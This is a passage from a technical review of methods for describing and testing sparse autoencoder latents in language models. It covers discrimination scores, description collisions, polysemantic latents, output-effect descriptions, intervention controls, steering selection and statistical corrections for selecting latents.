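In this example "plural nouns" is also too broad for A, since A doesn't fire on the neighbors. A description that perfectly predicted when its latent fires would also distinguish it from any latent that fires on different texts. The discrimination score therefore measures ordinary errors of precision and recall, but on texts where, judging by other latents, those errors are likely. This makes it a useful complement to hard negatives drawn from ordinary text.

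The test can't run if B fires everywhere A does, because there is then no text on which only A fires. The formula also gives no credit for ties, so vague descriptions would score below 0.5 if the scorer only answers yes or no. Counting a tie as half would fix this.

Testing a latent against eight neighbors, with four pairs each, takes 64 judgments. McCann estimates that this requires roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score, but that estimate seems to count a detection score as a single judgment. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages per latent in their detection test, so the new test might need no more compute. With 32 pairs, a useless description would usually score between about 0.33 and 0.67, so the test is precise enough to find clear failures. McCann proposes the score but doesn't run it, so there are no results yet for typical descriptions.

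The choice of neighbors also matters, because a search by firing overlap can miss latents with similar effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe two such latents for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" as a definite article, and the other on possessives such as "whose". They fire 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.019. But their decoder directions are quite similar, with a cosine of 0.74. Adding either direction where neither latent was firing made the model more likely to produce "aim", and the overall changes in its output were nearly the same.

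Describing what makes these two latents fire can easily separate them, but describing their effect on the output probably can't, so tests of an output description should include some neighbors chosen by decoder direction. This is only one pair, tested on 18 prompts, but such pairs don't seem rare. Zhang and Wang found that 21.5 percent of pairs with similar decoder directions fire at largely separate positions. They also found that the latents with the largest share of total activation tend to have the most near-duplicates, so this check is most important for those latents.

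### When a shared name does no harm

One objection is that latents in different layers may rightly share a name. A model that keeps track of a plural subject until the verb may carry this information through many layers. Since each autoencoder covers only one point in the model, the autoencoder at each layer could have its own latent for it. McCann accepts that such repetition can be informative about the model. Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers.

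The objection seems right, so the harm from a shared name depends on the claim. Sharing a name among many latents doesn't weaken the claim that "the model represents plural nouns in many layers". But "suppressing the plural-noun latent makes the model choose the wrong verb" is a claim about one latent, and nobody can check it without knowing which of the 101 the researchers suppressed. Giving the layer and latent number with the name identifies that latent.

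Latents can also share a description within the same layer and model component. The 101 "plural nouns" latents come from 18 combinations of layer and component, an average of 5.6 per combination. All ten latents labeled "she" come from a single combination.

Latents in different layers can also behave differently despite sharing a name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines three latents in layers 6, 19 and 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, all with the automatic description "references to coffee". They fire differently on the same text about coffee and have different effects when amplified or suppressed. The one in layer 29 responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". People who see the same name in several layers should compare how the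 latents fire before concluding that they track the same feature.

### Collisions between automatic descriptions

The same researchers found more than 150 latents in Llama whose descriptions mention coffee, but only those three descriptions match word for word. Counting identical descriptions would therefore find few collisions, but different wording doesn't guarantee that people can tell the latents apart. Five latents in layer 18 have descriptions such as "mentions of coffee and related terms" and "references to cafés and coffee culture". The researchers chose a list of ten terms to suit each description and measured all five latents on every list. The latent with the matching description responded most strongly on only two of the five lists, when one would be expected by chance.

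The test is small, with only ten terms per list, and short terms are a poor way to test a latent that needs context. For example, the latent described as "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" actually fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even in "We drank poison."

*SAEExplainer* measures collisions by similarity of meaning instead of exact wording. The researchers compared the decoder directions of every pair among 2,000 latents from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 10% of pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many were also among the 10% of all pairs with the most similar descriptions.

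| Source of the descriptions | Distant pairs with very similar descriptions |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 15.92% |
| Neuronpedia with Claude as the explainer | 6.66% |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% |

If the descriptions were unrelated to the decoder directions, the figure would be 10 percent. Neuronpedia's default descriptions do worse than that, probably in part because many are broad. For example, Neuronpedia describes one latent as "Technical terms related to web development and design" and another as "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer describes the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for filling and migrating databases.

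The comparison somewhat favors SAEExplainer, because its explainer takes the decoder direction as input and the test measures how well descriptions follow those directions. Two latents with very different directions can also call for similar descriptions, and Zhang and Wang's pair shows that latents with similar directions can call for different ones.

A small human test doesn't depend on decoder directions. Three annotators each read descriptions of 50 latents and chose, for each latent, which of two similar texts activates it. They averaged 43.7 correct answers with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would average 25. This resembles a discrimination test, except that the wrong text only has to leave the latent at zero and doesn't have to activate a particular neighbor.

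### One latent with several meanings

For a polysemantic latent, one description is often too few. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that keeps five:

1. It collects 1,000 text excerpts, up to 512 tokens long, from the top 1 percent of average activations.
2. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm sort the excerpts into five groups of similar ones.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro describes what the 20 strongest excerpts in each group have in common.
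4. The embedding model compares the five descriptions. If they are very similar, the unit probably has one meaning, and if they are dissimilar, it may have several.

For one neuron, nearly all the descriptions mention units of time, so a single description would be enough. Another neuron, in GPT-2 XL, had earlier been labeled "possibly monosemantic", but its descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles.

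Different groups can share the same trigger. The method makes five groups whether or not the unit has five meanings, and the embedding of a long excerpt may mostly reflect its topic. A latent that fires on "however" could end up with one group about law and another about cooking. Grouping short windows around the firing token would reduce this risk.

The researchers tested the descriptions much as FADE measures clarity. The score is the chance that a text written from a description activates the unit more than a control text does. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single description. But taking the best of five itself raises the score, since the best of five descriptions from other neurons still scored 0.65.

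The method gave no clear gain on sparse autoencoder latents. The best of its five descriptions scored 0.57 on GPT-2 latents, the same as a rival method's single description, and 0.54 on Gemma latents, where the rival's scored 0.58. The test may suit latents poorly, because it averages activations over a whole text and most latents fire on only a few tokens. The five descriptions were more alike for Gemma latents than for any other units in the study, which suggests that many of those latents need only one description.

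Another approach is to split the description instead of the examples. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write one broad description that includes every plausible cue, breaks it into single testable conditions, groups the similar ones, and refines a description for each group using the neuron's activations. It found between two and six meanings per neuron on average, depending on the model and layer, but didn't test sparse autoencoder latents. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) works with latents and tests several explanations of each in parallel.

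Several descriptions are better than one when the only phrase that covers every group also covers a great deal of text on which the latent stays at zero. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Suppose it fires on all 60 mentions of Socrates and all 40 of Los Angeles in a corpus with 10,000 proper names:

| Description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
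| Mentions of Socrates | 100% | 60% |
| Proper names | 1% | 100% |
| Mentions of Socrates, or of Los Angeles | 100% | 100% |

A tester can decide whether the latent needs two descriptions or just "proper names" by trying other names, such as Plato and San Francisco. If the latent stays at zero on them, it needs two descriptions. If it fires on most names, "proper names" is right and the two groups came from a narrow sample.

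Checking for a shared word can also avoid splitting a description unnecessarily. A latent in Llama has the description "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that it also fires on photographic exposure. The description "the word exposure" covers all three uses and is easier to test than three separate descriptions.

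Each description in a list needs its own held-out examples, because otherwise success on a common meaning can hide failure on a rare one. The list also needs to be scored as a whole, by predicting that the latent fires wherever any of the descriptions fits. A fair control is another latent's list of the same length, since a longer list is more likely to match by chance.

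## Testing what the latent does to the model's output

A description of the text that activates a latent does not establish how the latent affects the model's output. Its activation depends on its encoder weights, while its effect on the output depends on its decoder direction, and the training loss does not force the two to match in meaning.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but makes words about war more likely. Someone who knew only which inputs activate the unit would expect a higher activation to produce text about markets. The inputs and the effect together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

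Researchers had evidence of this gap by 2023. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates in GPT-4's most confident neuron descriptions and also tested the descriptions causally. The researchers treated each description as a claim that the neuron carries the named concept's influence on the output, and they tested the claim by intervening on the neuron. Even when the descriptions were the most confident, the neurons carried little or none of that influence. Latents could do better, since a single neuron may carry only a small share of a concept. But most explainers still describe latents the way GPT-4 described those neurons, from the text that activates them.

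### Changing an activation without damaging the rest

Researchers use three main interventions:

- They set a latent to zero on text where it fires, to see whether the model's predictions depend on it.
- They raise it, by adding to its activation or holding it at a high value, to see what it makes the model write.
- They swap in the value it has on another text. For example, they might run "The river burst its bank" but give the latent the activation it has on "bank" in "She deposited the check at the bank".

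All three have the same technical problem. To edit a latent, a researcher encodes the activation vector $h$ as a list of activations $z$, changes one of them to get $z'$, and decodes the new list. But the decoder's copy of the vector is imperfect. If $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, $b$ is the decoder's constant vector and $e$ is the reconstruction error, then

$$h = b + Dz + e$$

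Replacing $h$ with $b + Dz'$ changes the latent but also deletes $e$. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

The second form follows because $b + e = h - Dz$. If only one latent changes, the edit adds a multiple of that latent's decoder direction to the original vector.

The toy autoencoder from the first section rebuilt the vector (1.9, 3.0, 0.7) as (1.8, 3.0, 0.8), using activations of 3.0 for latent 4 and 1.0 for latent 5.

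| Edit | Error kept | Error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1.9, 3.0, 0.7) | (1.8, 3.0, 0.8) |
| Latent 5 set to zero | (1.9, 2.4, −0.1) | (1.8, 2.4, 0.0) |

If the researcher leaves out the reconstruction error, the vector changes even when no latent is edited. This can matter a lot in a real model, where reconstructions can be much less accurate. Suppose setting a latent to zero and dropping the error raises the model's prediction loss by 0.12, but dropping the error alone raises it by 0.10. Most of the 0.12 increase then comes from dropping the error.

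Even when the reconstruction error is kept, setting a latent's activation very high or activating two latents that never fire together can put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. The size of an edit is also hard to compare between autoencoders. Doubling the length of a decoder vector and halving the latent's activation gives the same product, so an activation of 5 can be a large change in one autoencoder and a small one in another.

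### Descriptions drawn from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to collect evidence about a latent's effect. The first, VocabProj, doesn't require running the model on any text. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. These scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token. VocabProj applies the same step to a latent's decoder direction $d$:

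$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d)$$

The model applies LayerNorm, a rescaling, just before this step. An explainer, GPT-4o mini, takes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and generates a description of what the latent promotes. Bricken's team used a similar calculation for the Arabic-script latent. This kind of calculation leaves out any effect of later layers on the direction.

The second method, TokenChange, accounts for the effect of the later layers. It holds the latent at a high activation on 32 random passages and averages the change in each token's logit. The explainer then receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

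The researchers compared these descriptions with ordinary ones written from the text that activates the latent most strongly. Each description had to pass two tests:

- **Input:** Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five.
- **Output:** The model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", at four strengths of intervention. It did the same for two other random latents. The description passed if a judge, GPT-4o mini, matched it to the right set of texts. Guessing succeeds a third of the time.

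Descriptions written from activating text did better on the input test, and those based on VocabProj or TokenChange did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma 2, the combinations improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 percent.

These methods are still far from reliable. The best output scores were about 66 percent for latents trained on the vector that passes from layer to layer, and 45 to 50 percent for units in a layer's feedforward part. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also call the output test fairly noisy. Because the methods depend on the model's vocabulary, they may work poorly for a latent that tracks something like position in a text, which doesn't correspond to any token.

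The researchers read and compared the two kinds of description for 100 latents whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions matched for 41 latents. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the other, and for another 23, the two covered different aspects that fit together. For example, one latent fires on references to political events and promotes words for days, weeks and months. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation.

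Output descriptions can also help find prompts that activate latents that seem dead. The researchers tried up to 1,600 prompts on each of 1,850 latents for which Neuronpedia had no activating text, basing the prompts on the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62 percent of the latents on the main vector and 9 percent of those in feedforward layers. However, 73 percent of the successes came from a prompt with only a beginning-of-text marker and one other token. Activation vectors near the start of a text can be unusual, so these successes are better evidence that the latents can fire than that they respond to what their descriptions name.

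### Reading the weights

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) studies a latent's role from its weights, without collecting activations or asking a language model for a description. It also looks at attention, the step in which a layer brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. Attention has several heads, and each gives every token a query and a key. A token takes most of its information from tokens whose keys match its query.

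| What they multiply | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Encoder weights and the vectors of input tokens | Which tokens tend to activate the latent |
| Decoder direction and the unembedding | Which next tokens the latent promotes |
| Decoder direction and the next layer's query weights | How the latent changes what its token attends to |
| Decoder direction and the next layer's key weights | How the latent changes how much later tokens attend to its token |

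Liu and Deng count a latent as having a coherent token meaning if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 meet these criteria for the tokens they promote. That share depends on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one reference layer, but its pattern across layers is fairly stable. In Gemma, the share is high in the first and last layers and lower in between. In Llama 3.1 8B, latents with coherent input tokens are common in early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Latents with coherent output tokens are almost absent at first but make up more than 50 percent of latents in the last layer. Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens and Llama doesn't, which may explain the difference.

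To test these calculations on real text, Liu and Deng set latents to zero where they fire strongly. They paired each latent that met the criteria with one that did not but that fired on the same token and had a decoder direction of the same length. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer, zeroing the latent that met the criteria had a larger effect on the logit of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for latents that met the criteria and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

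They ran the same kind of test on latents that seemed to specialize in attention. Removing a latent whose query matched only a few keys typically changed its token's attention at least 43 times as much as removing the paired latent. For latents whose keys attracted many queries, the typical ratio was at least 9. A latent can therefore have a clear role in directing attention even if neither its input nor its output tokens form a pattern, and a description based on tokens alone would miss that role.

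### Scoring a description of an effect

Paulo and colleagues turn a claim about a latent's effect into a score. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the latent raised. A scorer then reads each continuation and estimates how likely the description is as a statement of what the text contains in unusual amounts. If $c$ is the description, $y$ is the normal continuation and $y'$ is the edited one, the score is

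$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(c \mid y') - \log p(c \mid y)\big]$$

where the average is over prompts and continuations. Suppose the description "reputation" has a log-probability of −9 after the normal text and −5 after the edited text. That prompt contributes 4 to the average. If the edit doesn't make the description more likely, it contributes nothing.

A strong enough intervention can make the model write the same word over and over, whatever the prompt. The effect is then trivially easy to describe, and the description gets a high score. To prevent this, Paulo and colleagues compare latents at the same strength, which they define as

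$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $p$ gives the model's normal probabilities for the next token after prompt $x$, and $p_I$ gives them after the intervention. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.51 if the intervention moves two tokens from 50 percent each to 90 and 10 percent. The researchers adjust each latent's activation until the average divergence is within 10 percent of a chosen target. This avoids the problem that the same activation can mean different things for different latents.

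The test uses 40 prompts for each latent, each cut off at the first token on which the latent fires. For ten of the prompts, an explainer sees which tokens become more likely and describes the effect. The other 30 are used for scoring. The continuations are at most eight tokens long.

The "reputation" latent, which scored badly on detection, shows the advantage of testing a latent's effect on the output. It fires where the next words are likely to concern reputation, and many different sentences can precede such words. A scorer predicting where it fires would therefore have to do much of the model's next-word prediction itself, while describing its effect only requires noticing which words become more common.

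Descriptions of trained latents got higher intervention scores than shuffled descriptions or descriptions of latents from an autoencoder with random weights. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. Intervention scores are for descriptions of a latent's effect and fuzzing scores are for separate descriptions of its trigger, so the correlation suggests that latents with hard-to-describe triggers can have effects that are easier to describe. It doesn't show that accurate descriptions of triggers are bad at predicting output.

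### Choosing latents for steering

Anyone who steers a model by picking latents from a list of labels depends on the trigger being a good guide to the effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most promotes according to the unembedding. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest trigger tokens that are on this list. The output score measures whether raising the latent really makes a token on the list more likely. For the highest-ranked token on the list, they calculate

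$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among the $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary and $p$ is its probability. The output score is the value of $P$ with the latent raised minus its value without the change, after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

One latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on "primary", and its decoder direction also points to versions of that word. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Raising the latent's activation a lot makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Raising another latent, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, makes the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

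In a random sample of 6,800 latents from two Gemma models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Some of those few promoted words that often follow the text that activates them. For example, amplifying a latent associated with "contact" made the model write about "lenses". Latents with high input scores were mostly in early layers, while those with high output scores were mostly in later ones.

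Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed words in a 20-token continuation from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing latents at random made no difference. But the test is somewhat circular, because the selection and the result both depend on the same list of words. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a better test because a language model judges whether the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, with scores from 0 to 2.

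| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun by Arad's team without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it comes from their rerun rather than from selecting latents. Selecting latents raised the score over the rerun's by 86 percent in layer 20 and 21 percent in layer 31. The benchmark pairs each concept with one latent, so dropping a latent seems to drop its concept, and the remaining concepts may be easier. Leaving the reconstruction error out of the steering edit probably lowers every latent's score. Still, the results are good evidence that a latent's measured effect is a better guide to steering than what triggers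 it.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether whole autoencoders with better descriptions also steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models and compared their description scores from SAEBench with their steering scores from AxBench. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation was strongest ($\tau_b = 0.54$) when only about 50 latents fired per token, and there was no clear correlation when more than 500 did.

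Wang's team then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 52.5 percent over selection by output score, and the correlation with description scores fell to about zero. The confidence measure doesn't use the latent's meaning, so it only identifies latents with a large effect, which may not be the effect a user wants.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents whose activations correlate most strongly with a behavior was suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. This fits the poor results from amplifying supposed reasoning latents. The reason may be that a concept is split among several latents, so the top few miss others that steer about as well.

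### A successful edit through the wrong path

Even a latent that steers well may play no part in how the model normally produces the behavior. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, 2023) showed that an intervention can change the output as expected by activating a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but normally doesn't. The information that activates it can come from a part of the activation vector that has no effect on the output.

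The three-number model in the first section illustrates this argument. Its output is the sum of the second and third numbers, and its state is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. Suppose a latent reads from and writes to the direction (1, 1, 0). It fires on A and not on B, so it has a good trigger. The table shows the effect of editing that direction, and then of editing each number separately.

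| Edit | New state | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give B the latent's activation on A | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Set the latent to zero on A | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Copy only the first number from A to B | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Copy only the second number from A to B | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Copy only the third number from A to B | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The first two edits both bypass the third number and give the second a value, 1 or −1, that it doesn't have on either input. But because adding the latent produces A's output and removing it produces B's, a researcher would probably conclude from these edits that the latent causes the difference in output.

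Keeping the reconstruction error doesn't prevent this mistake. Using natural values doesn't prevent it either, because the resulting state (1, 1, 0) occurs on neither input, even though the latent's activation occurs on A. Editing the parts of the direction separately reveals the problem, because copying only the first number or only the second doesn't change B's output.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance how to divide a direction into such parts, so the check is much harder. Lamsiyah and colleagues also stress that the example doesn't show that all trained autoencoders have this problem. Makelov's team argue that a claim about the model's own mechanism needs more evidence than a successful edit, though they don't reject this kind of intervention. The problem matters less for steering, because an edit can be useful whichever path it takes.

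### Controls for an intervention

Each of these controls tests a different explanation for a change in output:

| Control | How to run it | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Encode and decode without changing any activation | Damage from the autoencoder |
| Random direction | Add a random vector of the same length at the same tokens | Any change of that size would do |
| Matched latent | Edit another latent that fires on the same token, by the same amount | Any latent would do |
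| Natural value | Use an activation that the latent has on real text | The effect occurs only at extreme activations |
| Range of strengths | Repeat the edit with smaller and larger changes | The result depends on one lucky setting |
| Off-target effects | Measure fluency, unrelated words and unrelated tasks | The edit changes or damages much more than the target |

If the edit keeps the reconstruction error, a null edit should leave the output unchanged, and any change points to a bug. If the edit drops the error, the null edit, rather than the untouched model, is the right baseline for the intervention.

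A random direction can be too weak a baseline. The model may barely respond to most directions, so many latents could outperform a random one even if their descriptions are wrong. A matched latent, as in Liu and Deng's tests, is a harder comparison. Vectors of the same length can also have very different effects on the output, so comparing them at the same KL divergence also helps.

The controls that matter depend on the claim. Suppose raising the "hair" latent increases the share of words about hair from 1 to 20 percent, while raising a matched latent leaves it at 1 percent. The "hair" latent makes the model write about hair, even if raising it that much also lowers the model's accuracy on arithmetic from 80 to 30 percent. But with that drop in accuracy, a developer couldn't use the setting to change the subject of a conversation without harming the model's other abilities.

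## Selecting a few latents from thousands without mistaking chance for meaning

Many projects start with a concept and look for a latent to match it. Someone who wants "the latent for sarcasm" collects sarcastic and sincere texts, ranks every latent by how differently it fires on the two sets, and names the winners. The candidate "reasoning" latents came from a ranking like this. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, use a simple version that scores latent $i$ by the gap between its average activations:

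$$g_i = \Big|\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{x \in T_1} a_i(x) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{x \in T_0} a_i(x)\Big|$$

Here $T_1$ contains $n_1$ texts with the concept, $T_0$ contains $n_0$ texts without it, and $a_i(x)$ is the latent's activation on the last token of text $x$. Some latent always ranks first, even if none tracks the concept.

### How many latents pass by luck

Suppose a researcher splits 200 web pages at random into two sets of 100 and tests each of 16,384 latents for a difference. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets come from the same source, as they do here. About 1 percent of the latents, or 164, would have a p-value below 0.01, though the real number would be somewhat lower because some latents never fire on so few pages. An explainer would probably generate a plausible explanation for nearly all of them.

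Even if no latent truly differs between the two sets of pages, the smallest of 16,384 independent p-values is typically about 0.00004. With 100 pages in each set, the latent with that p-value would show a standardized difference (Cohen's $d$) of nearly 0.6, a medium effect.

The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false discovery at 5 percent or less, each latent here needs a p-value below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. This is strict enough to miss many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false discoveries but limits the share of them to expect among the selected latents, called the false discovery rate. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

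$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the chosen rate. It then selects the first $k$ latents. The table applies both methods to ten invented p-values, at 5 percent.

| Latent | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| B | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| C | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
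| D | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| E | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| F | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| G to J | 0.12 to 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.035 to 0.050 | Neither |

Latent F would have passed an uncorrected threshold of 0.05. Latent C's p-value is above its limit, but the procedure selects it anyway because latent E, further down the list, has a p-value below its own limit.

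The difference is much larger for a whole dictionary. Suppose 30 of the 16,384 latents really differ between the sets and all 30 have tiny p-values. An uncorrected threshold of 0.01 selects about 194 latents, of which 84 percent are false discoveries. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10 percent selects about 33, of which about three are false.

That guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular sense, and latents can depend on one another in more complicated ways. The procedure also tests each latent separately, so two near-duplicates count as two discoveries.

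### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical method that accounts for correlations between latents. The method gives each latent a synthetic copy, called a knockoff. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other latents and their knockoffs as the original does. The method generates the knockoffs without using the labels, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what the real latents provide.

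A classifier then predicts the label from the latents and their copies together. Its training penalizes large coefficients, so a latent and its copy compete. Each latent gets the value

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the latent's coefficient and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the copy's. If a latent adds nothing to what the others reveal about the label, $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents at or below $-t$, $N_-(t)$, therefore gives an estimate of how many of the $N_+(t)$ latents at or above $t$ are useless. The method selects all latents with a value of at least $t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

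$$1 + N_-(t) \le q\,N_+(t)$$

Enkhbayar tested this with an autoencoder for Pythia-70M on 4,096 movie-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than latents, so the test included only the 512 latents, out of 32,768, with the highest average activation. With $q = 0.1$, the method kept 129, or 25 percent. By the formula, at most 11 of the 512 had a value at least as far below zero as the threshold was above it.

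The guarantee depends on the copies having the right distribution. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution with the latents' estimated correlations. But unlike a normal variable, a latent's activation is never negative and is often exactly zero. One of the selected latents fires on only 5 percent of the sentences, so its copy would have a very different distribution. Enkhbayar mentions this approximation in the abstract but later claims to make no assumption of normality. The 10 percent limit may still be roughly right. One could check by rerunning the method on many random shuffles of the labels, where it should select any latents in no more than 10 percent of runs.

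Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75 percent of the latents carry no signal about sentiment. That doesn't follow, because a latent can fail when its signal is weak or when another latent already supplies the same information. It may also track something real that has nothing to do with sentiment. The selected latents' average value is 5.4 times the typical size of the rejected ones' values, but the method selected latents by that value, so a large gap was inevitable.

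### Why the winner does worse on new text

A latent usually reaches the top of a ranking through a combination of a real difference and good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to new text. Suppose the true standardized differences vary across latents with a standard deviation of 0.10, and sampling error with 100 texts per set has a standard deviation of 0.14. If both are roughly normal, the share of an observed difference that will remain on average is

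$$\frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 0.14^2} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

A selected latent with an observed difference of 0.7 would therefore show an average difference of about 0.23 on new text. With 1,000 texts per set, the average on new text would be 83 percent of the observed difference. In either case, a fair estimate of the effect requires text that was not used to select the latent.

Splitting the data this way also makes the correction for multiple tests less severe. If the first half reduces the list to 20 latents, only those 20 need to be tested on the second half. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05/20, or 0.0025, instead of 0.000003.

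Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turn this into a complete workflow called HypotheSAEs. It looks for properties of text that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. They train a small autoencoder on embeddings of whole texts, so its latents describe texts and not single tokens, and proceed as follows:

1. **Select.** A regression predicts the outcome from all the latents, with a penalty strong enough that only 20 latents keep a non-zero coefficient.
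2. **Name.** GPT-4o compares ten texts on which the latent fires strongly with ten on which it fires weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the method keeps the description that best separates 200 other examples.
3. **Test.** GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts fit each description. A second regression checks whether the marks predict the outcome, at the threshold of 0.0025.

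The last step doesn't use the latents at all. It tests the words of the description, so a predictive latent with a bad description will probably fail. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much a description can lose. Let $S(Z)$ be the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts on which the latent fires and all others. Let $S(\hat{Z})$ be the same difference for texts that fit the description. Then

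$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[Z=0],\ \Pr[\hat{Z}=0])}$$

For example, suppose a latent has a difference of 0.30, its description has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.9, and both the latent and the described property are absent from 95 percent of texts. The description's difference is then at least $0.30 - 0.2/0.95$, or about 0.09.

Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 descriptions passed, compared with 24 for the best rival method. Headlines that mention being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and headlines that ask the reader a question got fewer. The 15 descriptions that failed had looked predictive on the training data. Some may have failed only because they overlap with other descriptions, since the regression measures only what each description adds to the others. When Movva and colleagues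 generated 100 descriptions for the speeches instead of 20, only 33 were significant.

### Differences that are real but irrelevant

Corrections and held-out text protect against chance results, but they don't help if the two sets of text differ in some way other than the concept. Suppose the sarcastic texts are 300 tokens long and the sincere ones are 100, and a latent fires at random on one token in 100. It will fire at least once in 95 percent of the sarcastic texts and 63 percent of the sincere ones. With 100 texts in each set, the p-value is about 0.00000003, well below the Bonferroni threshold. More data from the same collection would lower the p-value further.

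Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished human from ChatGPT text in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the probability that a random text of one kind gets a higher value than a random text of the other, so 0.5 is chance. But the latent fires mainly on periods and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space, and the researchers ranked latents using only the last token. Another latent identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.78, although its description is about strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation.

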